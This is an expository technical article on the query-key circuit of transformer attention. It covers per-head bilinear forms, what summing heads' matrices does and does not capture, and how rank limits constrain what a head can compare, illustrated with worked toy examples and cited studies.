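# The query-key circuit of multi-head attention: per-head bilinear forms, their sum and their rank limits

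## How does an attention head score a pair of tokens?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, and GPT-3 and most later language models are variants of it. Its characteristic component is the attention head, which moves information between positions in the sequence. The query-key circuit is the part of the head that computes a number for every pair of positions, and these numbers determine how much information each position receives from each of the others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, are interested in this circuit because its weights combine into a single matrix per head, which they can study without running the model on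 any text.

### From two vectors to a weight

A Transformer first replaces each token with a vector from a learned table. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. The column vector x_i, of length d_model, is the residual stream at position i.

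An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. Each head compares tokens using vectors of length d_head, which is much smaller than d_model. The original Transformer had a d_model of 512 and eight heads per layer, each with a d_head of 64. Elhage and colleagues put the typical ratio of d_head to d_model between a tenth and a hundredth.

Take one head h and two positions: i, which receives information, and j, a possible source. The computation runs as follows.

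1. The head multiplies x_i by a matrix W_Q^h, which has d_head rows and d_model columns. The result, q_i = W_Q^h x_i, is the query of position i.
2. It multiplies x_j by a second matrix of the same shape. The result, k_j = W_K^h x_j, is the key of position j.
3. It takes the dot product of the two, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This gives one number, the attention score s_ij = q_i^T k_j.
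4. It divides the score by the square root of d_head.
5. It repeats this for every j from which position i may receive information, and applies the softmax to the resulting list: it exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of all the exponentials.
6. It multiplies each x_j by a third matrix, W_V^h, to get a value vector v_j, and adds up the value vectors, weighting each with its softmax output. An output matrix W_O^h turns the sum back into a vector of length d_model, and the head adds that vector to the residual stream at position i.

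Written out, step 5 is

A_ij = exp(s_ij / √d_head) / Σ_m exp(s_im / √d_head).

The weights A_ij, which are positive and sum to one for each i, form the attention pattern. In models that predict the next token, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity. Their weights are then zero, so no position receives information from those after it.

Step 4 divides by √d_head to control the spread of the scores. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head, so with d_head = 64 a typical score has a size of about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny, which slows learning. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1. This argument assumes random vectors, and a trained head can still produce large scores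 if its weights grow. Because the divisor is the same for every pair, *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) absorbs it into the weights, and below it appears only where the size of a number depends on it.

### The score as a bilinear form

Queries and keys are intermediate results. Substituting their definitions into the dot product gives

s_ij = (W_Q^h x_i)^T (W_K^h x_j) = x_i^T (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h x_j = x_i^T W_QK^h x_j,

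where W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h is the query-key matrix of the head, with d_model rows and d_model columns. The score is now a direct function of two residual stream vectors, and the small space in the middle has dropped out of the notation.

A function of this type, x^T M y for a fixed matrix M, is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed. If x = a + b, then x^T M y = a^T M y + b^T M y, and the same holds when y is a sum. This matters for interpretation because a residual stream vector is a sum of contributions, so the score of two such vectors is a sum of scores, one for each pair of contributions. The dot product is the special case where M is the identity matrix. Unlike the dot product, x^T M y generally changes when x and y are swapped.

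A toy head makes this concrete. Let d_model = 3 and d_head = 1, so that W_Q and W_K are single rows and every query and key is a single number:

W_Q = (1, 2, 0), W_K = (0, 1, −1).

The sequence has three tokens, and position 3 is the receiving position. Its vector is (0, 1, 1), so its query is 1×0 + 2×1 + 0×1 = 2. Each score is 2 times the corresponding key. Dividing by the square root of the head dimension leaves the scores unchanged, since √1 = 1.

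| Position | Residual stream vector | Key | Score from position 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.867 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 3) | −1 | −2 | 0.016 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.117 |

The product (W_Q)^T W_K gives the same score. Its rows are (0, 1, −1), (0, 2, −2) and (0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the vector of position 1 gives (1, 2, 0), whose dot product with the vector of position 3, (0, 1, 1), is 2. If the two positions swap roles (ignoring the mask), position 1 has a query of 7 and position 3 has a key of 0, so the score changes from 2 to 0.

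A third way to get the scores is to fix the query position and multiply its vector into the matrix first, as Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) do in one of the proofs in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. For position 3 this gives x_3^T W_QK = (0, 2, −2), and each score is the dot product of this vector with the source's residual stream vector. So for any given query, a head ranks all possible sources along a single direction in the residual stream, and that direction generally changes with the query.

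The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The toy matrix has rank 1 because each of its rows is a multiple of (0, 1, −1), whereas the 3 by 3 identity matrix has rank 3. The toy matrix's rank equals d_head, and the rank of a query-key matrix can never exceed d_head, however large d_model is.

### Why only the product matters, and why no model computes it

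Different queries and keys can give exactly the same scores. Double W_Q in the toy head and halve W_K: the query of position 3 becomes 4, the key of position 1 becomes 0.5, and the score is still 2. Morrow proves the general version. For any invertible matrix S with d_head rows and columns, replacing W_Q by S W_Q and W_K by (S^−1)^T W_K leaves the product unchanged, because S and its inverse cancel in the middle. The individual entries of a query vector therefore have no meaning of their own, since one could rotate or stretch the whole query space, compensate in the keys, and have the same head. (Some position encodings act on queries and keys after the projection, and these remove part of this freedom.)

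S has d_head² entries. For a head of the original Transformer, that is 4,096, compared with 65,536 entries in W_Q and W_K together, so a sixteenth of the degrees of freedom in those two matrices have no effect on any score. Morrow derives this fraction as 1/(2H) for H heads that divide d_model evenly, and argues from it that multi-head attention wastes fewer parameters than a single full-width head would. For interpreting a head's weights, W_QK^h is a better choice than the separate factors because it doesn't have their ambiguity.

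Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, also analyse the combined matrix throughout, noting that models keep the factors separate only for efficiency. With the sizes of the original Transformer, W_QK^h would hold 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers, four times as many as the two factors together. Comparing an already computed query and key takes 64 multiplications, while comparing two vectors in the full space takes 512, and a head has to do this for every pair of positions. Elhage and colleagues recommend thinking in terms of the merged matrix, but they call computing attention that way "horribly inefficient" and advise keeping the factored form even in analysis wherever possible. W_QK^h describes exactly what the head computes, but a running model does not store it.

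### Where a head attends and what it moves

Steps 1 to 5 produce the attention pattern. Step 6 uses the pattern but involves two other matrices, and these also merge. The output of head h at position i is

Σ_j A_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV^h x_j.

Elhage and colleagues split a head into two circuits. The QK circuit, built on W_QK^h, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, built on W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^h, determines what the head adds to the receiving position for each source it attends to.

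The QK and OV circuits can use different information. If the toy head has W_V = (1, 0, 0) and W_O is the column (0, 0, 1), its OV circuit copies the first coordinate of the source into the third coordinate of the receiver. The values of the three positions are 5, 1 and 0, and the head adds their attention-weighted sum, 4.35, to the third coordinate at position 3. Nearly all of that sum comes from the 5 in the vector of position 1, but the first entry of W_K is zero, so the 5 had no effect on how much attention position 1 received. Many heads in real models also select a source by one property and copy another.

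Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment, which they call freezing the attention patterns, to justify studying the two circuits separately even though the model always runs them together. They run the model once on a text and record every attention pattern, then run it again with the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The second run therefore doesn't depend on the softmax. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring layer normalisation, the logits (the model's scores for each possible next token) become a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity in such a model is in the patterns.

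In the toy head, doubling the vector of position 1 to (10, 2, 0) with the old attention weights frozen exactly doubles that position's contribution, and the head writes 8.68. Without freezing, the key of position 1 also doubles, which raises its score to 4 and its weight to 0.98, and the head writes 9.80. The frozen run therefore correctly measures what the position contributes through the OV circuit at a given attention weight, but it does not correctly predict what the model would do with the changed input. The QK and OV circuits are also more cleanly separated within a head than across layers. A later head's QK circuit can depend on an earlier head's OV circuit, because the later head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that includes the earlier head's output.

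### What the softmax ignores

The softmax preserves order: for a given query, the source with the higher score gets the higher weight. Adding the same number c to all of a query's scores leaves the weights unchanged, because each exponential and the sum in the denominator are multiplied by exp(c), which cancels. In the toy head, the scores 12, 8 and 10 would give the same weights as 2, −2 and 0.

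The number c can depend on the query in any way, but it cannot depend on the source. This has practical consequences for bias terms. Many implementations add a learned constant vector b_K to every key. This adds the term q_i^T b_K to the score, which is the same for all j, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* concludes that the key bias is redundant.

The same 2023 paper finds that a query bias does matter, because it adds b_Q^T k_j to each score, and this term varies from source to source. In the toy head, a key bias of 5 changes the scores to the 12, 8 and 10 just mentioned but leaves the attention weights unchanged. A query bias of 1 instead changes the scores to 3, −3 and 0 and raises the weight of position 1 from 0.87 to 0.95. Menary and colleagues interpret the query-bias term as a preference for certain sources regardless of the query.

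It follows that a single attention score carries no information. A score of 2 may mean nearly all of the attention or nearly none, depending on the other scores in the list. What counts is the difference between two sources j and m,

s_ij − s_im = x_i^T W_QK^h (x_j − x_m),

and whatever the two source vectors have in common drops out of it. The ratio of their weights is the exponential of this difference divided by √d_head. In the toy head a difference of 2 between positions 1 and 3 makes the first weight about 7.4 times the second; a head with d_head = 64 would need a difference of 16 for the same ratio.

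Multiplying all the scores by the same factor does change the attention weights. If all the scores in the toy example double, the weight of position 1 goes from 0.87 to 0.98. Menary and colleagues describe such a factor as an inverse temperature. A large factor concentrates attention on the top-scoring source, and one close to zero spreads it evenly. The size of the entries in W_QK^h therefore matters, but only through the differences between the scores of sources for the same query. Elhage and colleagues, who searched their models for large query-key entries, warn that the entries are not comparable between different queries and that they know of no clearly right way to normalise them.

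## Why do the heads' forms add up to one matrix, and does the model ever use it?

A layer of the original Transformer has eight heads and therefore eight query-key matrices. Implementations usually stack the eight W_Q^h vertically into one large query matrix W_Q, and build one large key matrix W_K the same way. With H heads, both have H × d_head rows and d_model columns, so in the original Transformer they are 512 by 512. For a single head, the product of the transposed query matrix and the key matrix gave every score. The same product of the stacked matrices has a simple but more limited meaning.

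### Multiplying the stacks

Transposing a stack puts its blocks side by side, and a row of blocks times a column of blocks works like a dot product:

W_Q^T W_K = (W_Q^1)^T W_K^1 + … + (W_Q^H)^T W_K^H = Σ_h W_QK^h.

Each block on the left multiplies only the corresponding block on the right, so no term pairs one head's queries with another head's keys. Likewise, if we concatenate all the heads' queries at position i into one vector and their keys at position j into another, the dot product of the two vectors is the sum of the heads' scores, Σ_h s_ij^h.

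The toy head from the previous section had W_Q = (1, 2, 0) and W_K = (0, 1, −1), and its score for the query at position 3 and the key at position 1 was 2. Suppose a second head has W_Q = (0, 0, 1) and W_K = (1, 0, 0). Its query at position 3 is 1 and its key at position 1 is 5, so its score is 5. The sum of the two heads' matrices has rows (0, 1, −1), (0, 2, −2) and (1, 0, 0), and it gives the same pair of positions a score of 7.

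Elhage and colleagues apply the same block multiplication to the output of the layer. The heads' results are usually described as being stacked and multiplied by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into blocks shows that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own W_O^h and adding the outputs. The model does this addition in the residual stream. With queries and keys, it computes a dot product for each head's segment but doesn't add the H scores together. Instead, it applies a softmax to each head's scores separately. The sum Σ_h W_QK^h can be computed from the weights, but a standard forward pass never computes it or the scores it would give.

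### Does multi-head attention do what the sum would do?

Saponati and colleagues state the identity in a remark on multi-head attention. They describe a single head by the expression Σ_j s_ij x_j, which weights each token vector by its raw score. For several heads, they replace the single query-key matrix with Σ_h W_QK^h and draw the stronger conclusion that multi-head attention performs "the same operations". This is correct for the expression as written, because raw scores add. But the expression omits each head's own softmax and OV circuit.

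A layer with H heads writes

Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h W_OV^h x_j

at position i. The weights A_ij^h come from H separate softmaxes, and a softmax of a sum is not a sum of softmaxes. The remark also describes the heads as projecting onto the convex hull of the token vectors, which is the set of their weighted averages. Softmax weights do give a weighted average, but raw scores can be negative and need not sum to one. As for the OV circuit, Saponati and colleagues set the value matrix aside in the single-head case because it acts on every token vector in the same way. That argument does not carry over to several heads, since one cannot factor a common matrix out of the sum when every head has a different W_OV^h.

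### Adding scores multiplies attention patterns

Suppose that a layer did add its heads' scores and apply a single softmax. For two heads and a fixed query position, and with scores already divided by √d_head, the weight on source j would be

exp(s_j^1 + s_j^2) / Σ_m exp(s_m^1 + s_m^2) = A_j^1 A_j^2 / Σ_m A_m^1 A_m^2.

The equality follows from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by both heads' softmax denominators. Summing the heads' scores therefore multiplies their attention patterns entry by entry and rescales the result to sum to one. A source gets a large share of this product only if no head gives it a weight near zero. A real layer adds the heads' outputs instead, so a source can contribute even if only one head attends to it.

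An example with three keys shows how far apart the two can be.

| Key | Score, head 1 | Score, head 2 | Summed score | Weight, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Mean weight | Softmax of summed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Each head gives the third key about 27% of its attention, less than it gives its top key. The softmax of the summed scores gives the third key 79%, because it is the only key that both heads score highly. If the two heads had the same OV circuit, the layer's output would depend only on the mean of the two attention patterns, which gives the third key the least weight. Saponati and colleagues say that the order-preserving property of the softmax generalises to multi-head attention. The property holds within each head but fails for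 the summed scores, because they rank the third key first and the mean pattern ranks it last.

No other single query-key matrix could replace the two heads either. Under one softmax, the ratio of two sources' weights depends only on their own two scores. If we remove the second key from the example, head 1 gives 0.73 to the first key and 0.27 to the third, head 2 gives them 0.05 and 0.95, and the means are 0.39 and 0.61. The third key now has a higher mean weight than the first, a reversal that one softmax could not produce because neither head's scores for these keys have changed.

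### When the sum does describe the layer

With one head, the sum is simply that head's matrix. It is also exact for attention without a softmax, often called linear attention, if all heads share one OV circuit W. The output is then

Σ_h Σ_j s_ij^h W x_j = W Σ_j (x_i^T [Σ_h W_QK^h] x_j) x_j,

which is the expression of Saponati and colleagues with W in front. In such a layer, two heads with a d_head of 64 do nothing that one head with a d_head of 128 could not do.

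With the softmax in place, the sum can still be a good approximation if the scores are small. For small s, exp(s) is approximately 1 + s. With n sources and a mean score of s̄, the weight on source j becomes

A_j ≈ (1 + s_j) / (n + n s̄) ≈ (1/n)(1 + s_j − s̄),

with an error of the order of the squared scores. To first order, then, a head starts from uniform attention and shifts each weight in proportion to how far that source's score lies above or below the mean. These shifts are linear in the scores, so they add across heads. If the heads share an OV circuit W, the layer writes

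W [ H x̄ + (1/n) Σ_j (S_j − S̄) x_j ],

where x̄ is the mean of the source vectors, S_j is the summed score of source j, and S̄ is the mean of the summed scores. The summed matrix now determines everything that depends on the query.

The approximation is close when all the scores in the three-key example are divided by ten. The summed scores are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The two heads together give the keys 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70 units of attention, and the formula predicts 0.64, 0.64 and 0.71. The third key now gets the most attention in both. With the original scores, the formula would give the third key 1.11 units, while the true figure is 0.53. The approximation therefore can't describe a head that puts most of its attention on one source out of many.

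Small scores alone aren't enough. The heads must also share an OV circuit, which a standard Transformer does nothing to enforce. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained small one-layer attention models on a prediction task. Each sequence contains 40 examples, each pairing a vector x_l of five random numbers with a response y_l. The response is a weighted sum of the five numbers plus noise, with weights that change from sequence to sequence. The model then has to predict the response for a new vector x_q.

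Training a two-head layer from random weights gave the heads opposite weights. In the block that compares x_q with the example vectors, one head's query-key matrix is about 0.13 times the identity and the other's is about −0.13 times the identity. The heads also multiply the responses they attend to by opposite factors, about 3.5 and −3.5. The two query-key blocks sum to approximately zero, so a layer that used this sum would spread its attention evenly over the 40 examples whatever x_q was, and could not use x_q to predict anything.

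The trained layer does predict. Its output is 3.5 Σ_l y_l (A_l^+ − A_l^−), where A^+ and A^− are the patterns of the positive and the negative head. The scores are fairly small, so the expansion applies: the uniform parts cancel, the shifts have opposite signs, and the difference doubles them. With n = 40, the prediction is approximately

(0.91/n) Σ_l y_l (x_l − x̄)^T x_q,

where 0.91 is 2 × 3.5 × 0.13. He and colleagues identify this predictor as one step of gradient descent on the examples, with a correction for their mean, and they find that it has a lower error than the single-head model. Each head contributes the product of its query-key factor and its output factor. Both products are positive, so the heads' contributions add up even though their query-key matrices cancel. This is a toy model, without position encodings or layer normalisation, but nobody built the cancellation into it.

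### What the sum forgets

The queries and keys within a single head can be remixed without changing W_QK^h. The summed matrix also allows remixing across heads. For any invertible matrix G with H × d_head rows and columns, replacing the stacked W_Q by G W_Q and the stacked W_K by (G^−1)^T W_K leaves the product of the stacks unchanged, even if G blends rows that belong to different heads.

Suppose there are two heads with d_head = 1 and d_model = 2, and both stacked matrices are the identity. Head 1 multiplies the first coordinates of the two tokens, head 2 multiplies the second coordinates, and the summed matrix is the identity. Let G have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The stacked query matrix then equals G, and the stacked key matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Head 1's query-key matrix now has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), and head 2's has the rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). These still add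 up to the identity, but head 1's scores have changed. For a receiving position with the vector (0, 1), it previously gave every source a score of 0, and now it gives each source a score equal to the source's first coordinate.

If the rows of each stack are linearly independent, a remix G leaves every head's matrix unchanged exactly when G is block-diagonal, with a separate remix inside each head. To see this, let P_h be the diagonal matrix with ones in the d_head places that belong to head h and zeros elsewhere, so that W_QK^h = W_Q^T P_h W_K. After the remix, the head's matrix is W_Q^T G^T P_h (G^T)^−1 W_K. Because the rows are independent, the two expressions agree for every h exactly when G^T P_h = P_h G^T for every h, which means that every entry of G linking two different heads is zero.

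In a layer of the original Transformer, the stacked query and key weights together hold 524,288 numbers. Of these degrees of freedom, 8 × 64² = 32,768 only remix dimensions within heads, without changing any head's query-key matrix. The eight query-key matrices therefore have 491,520 degrees of freedom between them. Their sum has only 262,144 entries, so it keeps little more than half of those degrees of freedom.

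The information lost in the sum affects what the layer computes. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that heads with distinct query-key matrices cannot cancel each other's outputs on every input unless all their OV matrices are zero. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) state what this implies for two layers that compute the same function. If all the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads in the same layer have the same query-key matrix, as is true of almost all random weights, then the two layers have the same number of heads, and reordering the first layer's heads and remixing within each head turns it into the second. Under these conditions, a remix across heads that changes the set of query-key matrices also changes what the layer computes, even though the sum stays the same.

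These results are for attention without position encodings. Tran and colleagues show that adding sinusoidal encodings to the input vectors leaves the freedom within heads unchanged. Rotary encodings reduce this freedom because they rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position, and a remix preserves the scores at all distances only if it commutes with these rotations. Only one rotation and one rescaling remain for each pair of coordinates, as *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) also reports. A head with d_head = 64 then has 64 free numbers instead of 4,096.

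The sum can also change while the layer's function stays the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that a head can be split in two. Both new heads keep the original query-key matrix, and their OV matrices are α and 1 − α times the original. They have the same attention pattern, so their outputs add up to what the single head wrote, but the summed matrix now counts the query-key matrix twice. (The theorem in Tran and colleagues excludes this case, because the two heads have equal query-key matrices.)

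The four-head model of He and colleagues has something close to such a split. One head is positive, two are negative, and the fourth has almost no effect. The two negative heads divide the output factor that a single negative head has in the two-head model. The two models make nearly identical predictions, but the query-key blocks that cancel in the two-head model add up to about −0.13 times the identity in the four-head model. This is a reason to be cautious about any measurement on the summed matrix, including the symmetry scores that Saponati and colleagues compute for it.

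### Architectures in which heads share scores or directions

A layer could use summed scores if its heads interacted before the softmax. In *Talking-Heads Attention*, Shazeer and Lan (2020) add a learned linear map that mixes the heads' scores just before the softmax, and another that mixes their attention weights just after it. They report better predictions of masked words and better results on language comprehension tasks. *Multi-Token Attention* (2025) uses a similar operation within small groups of heads. In a group of two, the first head's new score is w_11 s^1 + w_12 s^2, with learned weights. If both weights equal one, this head applies the softmax to the summed score. Other weights raise the two patterns to different powers before multiplying them. Mixing after the softmax instead adds the patterns, as in the column of means in the three-key table. These models can learn to use the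 sum, but their design doesn't favour it over any other combination.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, let heads share query and key directions while keeping their scores separate. In their "collaborative" layer, all heads use the same two projections, W̃_Q and W̃_K, and head h has a mixing vector m_h that gives each shared dimension a weight. Its query-key matrix is

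W_QK^h = W̃_Q^T diag(m_h) W̃_K,

where diag(m_h) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of m_h. A standard layer is the special case in which m_h has ones in the places that belong to head h and zeros elsewhere, so that diag(m_h) is the matrix P_h from above. Adding up these vectors gives a vector of ones. The summed matrix is therefore the query-key matrix of a head that weights every dimension equally, and a standard layer with several heads has no such head.

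The summed matrix partly motivated the design. Cordonnier and colleagues studied BERT-base, a language model with 12 heads per layer and a d_head of 64. They found that a third of the 768 dimensions captures almost all the energy (the sum of the squared singular values) of W_Q^T W_K, although the individual heads' matrices show no such concentration on average. They infer that the heads use overlapping directions, which is possible but doesn't follow from the sum alone. If four of the 12 heads had much larger query-key matrices than the other eight, their 4 × 64 = 256 dimensions would hold nearly all the energy even if no two heads shared a direction.

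Training experiments are more direct evidence that heads can share. Cordonnier and colleagues trained English-to-German translation models with eight heads and varied the total number of query-key dimensions in a layer. The models' BLEU scores, which measure agreement with reference translations, were as follows.

| Total query-key dimensions | Standard heads | Collaborative heads |
|---|---|---|
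| 512 | 27.40 | 27.58 |
| 256 | 27.10 | 27.41 |
| 128 | 26.89 | 27.40 |
| 64 | 26.77 | 27.31 |

The collaborative model with 128 dimensions matches the standard model with 512. Comparisons within a row are uneven because at 128 dimensions a standard head has only 16, while each collaborative head can use all 128. That also explains why the smaller model saves parameters (53.8 million instead of 60.9 million) but not training time (18.4 hours, against 18.0 for the full standard model). On ImageNet, a collaborative image classifier with 192 dimensions reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for standard heads with 192 dimensions in total and 68.1% for standard heads with 768.

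Cordonnier and colleagues also converted trained models. They stacked the separate W_QK^h into a three-dimensional array, because summing them would have lost the differences between heads. They then looked for one set of query and key directions from which they could rebuild every head, using a different mixing vector for each. An exact solution always exists with as many shared dimensions as the original layer has in total, because the standard layer is a special case. With fewer, the method approximates. BERT-base averaged 83.0 on GLUE, a collection of language comprehension tasks. After it was converted and fine-tuned again, it averaged 82.5 with 384 dimensions, 81.7 with 256 and 77.6 with 128. ALBERT, which reuses one attention layer at every depth, lost more, falling from 85.3 to 77.9 with 384 dimensions. Cordonnier and colleagues suspect that the reuse forces its heads to rely on more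 distinct directions, which would leave less to share.

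## What does the rank limit keep a head from seeing?

A head compares sources along the direction x_i^T W_QK^h, which changes with the query x_i but is always a linear combination of the rows of W_QK^h. The rank of W_QK^h is therefore the number of independent directions along which the head can compare sources, over all queries.

### The bound, and when a head reaches it

Each row of W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h is a combination of the rows of W_K^h, with coefficients from one column of W_Q^h. Since W_K^h has only d_head rows, all d_model rows of the product lie in a space of at most d_head dimensions:

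rank(W_QK^h) ≤ d_head.

The rank of (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h equals d_head exactly when W_Q^h and W_K^h both have linearly independent rows. If the rows of W_K^h are independent, every vector of length d_head is the key of some residual stream vector. Multiplying these keys by (W_Q^h)^T gives every linear combination of the rows of W_Q^h, and these combinations form a d_head-dimensional space if those rows are independent too. If either matrix has a rank below d_head, the rank of the product cannot exceed that lower rank.

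Random weights have linearly independent rows with probability one, and training doesn't seem to change this. In *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, O'Desky (2026) examined 9,512 heads in fourteen open language models and found that the symmetrised matrix W_QK^h + (W_QK^h)^T has 2 × d_head nonzero eigenvalues in every head. This is possible only if W_QK^h has rank d_head.

GPT-2 small has a d_model of 768 and 12 heads per layer, each with a d_head of 64. Each head's query-key matrix is therefore 768 × 768 but has a rank of at most 64. Its two factors have 2 × 64 × 768 = 98,304 parameters, a sixth of the 589,824 in an unrestricted matrix of the same size.

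### Directions that no score depends on

If W_K^h z = 0, adding the vector z to a source's residual stream doesn't change the source's key, so its score stays the same for every possible query. These vectors form the key-side null space, which has at least d_model − d_head dimensions. The vectors with W_Q^h z = 0 form the query-side null space, which also has at least d_model − d_head dimensions. Adding one of them to the receiving position leaves all of that position's scores unchanged. In GPT-2 small, each null space takes up at least 704 of the 768 dimensions.

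In the toy head from the first section, with W_Q = (1, 2, 0) and W_K = (0, 1, −1), the null space on the key side contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the null space on the query side contains (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector (0, 1, 1) has a key of 0 but a query of 2, so a direction that doesn't affect the score at the source position can still affect it at the receiving position.

Mixing the query and key coordinates within a head doesn't change the null spaces, because the rows of W_K^h keep the same span and so send the same vectors to zero. A direction in both null spaces can't directly affect where the head attends, but the OV circuit may still copy it. Because layer normalisation rescales each vector before the head reads it, a large change in a null direction can also shrink everything else in the vector.

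Most directions lie only partly in a head's null space. For a random unit vector, the share of squared length outside the null space is on average d_head/d_model, or 1/12 in GPT-2 small, so the part the head can read has a length of about 0.29. A feature that training has not aligned with the head will typically reach it at reduced strength, and disappears completely only if it lies exactly in the null space.

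### What a low-rank score cannot compute

The dot product x_i^T x_j is a natural way to find the source most similar to the receiving position. To compute it, W_QK^h would have to be the identity matrix, which has rank d_model, so a head with d_head smaller than d_model cannot do so. For any unit vector z in the key null space, z^T W_QK^h z is 0, while the dot product of z with itself is 1. A head can only measure similarity within a subspace of at most d_head dimensions.

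Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, show how the rank limit hurts performance on the kind of in-context regression that He and colleagues studied. He and colleagues used vectors with only five entries, so a rank of five was enough. Kuang and colleagues trained six-layer models with eight heads per layer on longer vectors. Across a range of model sizes, the models couldn't solve the task unless d_head was nearly as large as the number of entries in each input vector. The task is unusually hard for low-rank heads because its inputs have no redundancy. In language, a head may only need to compare a few properties of two tokens.

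Attention does not require a low-rank form. Luong and colleagues used a single unrestricted matrix in 2015, and Vaswani and colleagues replaced it with the product of two thin matrices, as Kuang and colleagues recount. The product takes less memory and compute, and the saving grows with the number of heads. In each layer of GPT-2 small, twelve unrestricted matrices would have 7.1 million parameters in total, compared with 1.2 million for the factored ones.

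Vaswani and colleagues also set d_head to d_model divided by the number of heads. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the standard rule, which keeps the number of parameters in the layer fixed however many heads it has. The heads' rank limits then add up to d_model, so doubling the number of heads halves the number of directions each head can use to compare tokens.

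A query-key matrix can have few parameters and still have high rank. Kuang and colleagues replace the product of the query and key weights with structured matrices, such as a "block tensor train", which multiplies two block-diagonal matrices with fixed reorderings of the coordinates in between. With a d_model of 1,024, the smallest version has 65,536 parameters and can reach the full rank of 1,024. A standard head with a d_head of 64 would have 131,072 parameters and a rank of 64. In the regression task, the structured heads had lower errors than standard ones at every compute budget. But they are in effect heads with longer queries and keys, so they need more computation to compare tokens, which offsets part of the saving in parameters.

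### The score as a sum of at most d_head products

The singular value decomposition splits a query-key matrix into its rank's worth of simple pieces:

W_QK^h = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_r^T, so s_ij = Σ_r σ_r (u_r^T x_i)(v_r^T x_j).

The sum has at most d_head terms. Each term, or singular component, has a query direction u_r, a key direction v_r and a positive strength σ_r. It multiplies the amount of u_r at the receiving position by the amount of v_r at the source and by σ_r. The query directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the key directions. The toy head has one component, with u = (1, 2, 0)/√5, v = (0, 1, −1)/√2 and σ = √10. Position 3 has 2/√5 of the query direction and position 1 has 1/√2 of the key direction. The product of these two amounts and √10 is the score of 2.

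The dot product of a query and a key is also a sum of d_head products, one for each coordinate, but remixing within the head changes those coordinates. The singular components depend only on W_QK^h and are unique up to a joint change of sign in u_r and v_r, unless two strengths are equal.

The singular components depend on how we measure angles and lengths in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. This only rotates the singular components. If we ignore layer normalisation, stretching the residual stream and compensating in the weights also leaves the behaviour unchanged, but it can reorder the components.

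Suppose a head with d_model = 2 has a diagonal query-key matrix with entries 2 and 1. Its strongest component compares the first coordinates of the two tokens. If the model instead stored the first coordinate of every vector at twice its size, the first entry of the matrix would have to fall from 2 to 2/4 = 0.5 to keep the scores the same. The strongest component would then compare the second coordinates, even though no score had changed. The rank would still be 2, because an invertible change of coordinates can't alter it.

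Layer normalisation uses the usual dot product to measure a vector's length, which is a reason to use the standard decomposition by default. Even then, the component with the largest σ_r may not contribute most to the scores on real text.

### The rank of a whole layer

The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, and no matrix with d_model rows can have a rank above d_model. For the summed query-key matrix this gives

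rank(Σ_h W_QK^h) ≤ min(d_model, Σ_h rank(W_QK^h)).

In GPT-2 small the heads' ranks add up to at most 12 × 64 = 768, which equals d_model, so the sum of their bilinear forms can have full rank. It does exactly when the stacked query matrix and the stacked key matrix are both invertible. No direction is then in the null space of every head, on either the query or the key side. The layer's attention scores can therefore depend on every direction in the residual stream, even though each head has a null space of at least 704 dimensions on each side.

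The bound becomes tighter when heads share keys. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own W_Q^h, but all the heads in a group use the same key matrix. Writing W_K^g for the key matrix of group g, the contribution of that group to the sum is

Σ_{h in g} (W_Q^h)^T W_K^g = (Σ_{h in g} W_Q^h)^T W_K^g.

If a group of heads shares a key matrix, the sum of their query-key matrices equals the query-key matrix of one head whose query matrix is the sum of theirs, so its rank is at most d_head. With G groups, the sum over all heads has rank at most G × d_head. If all heads share one key matrix, the rank is at most d_head.

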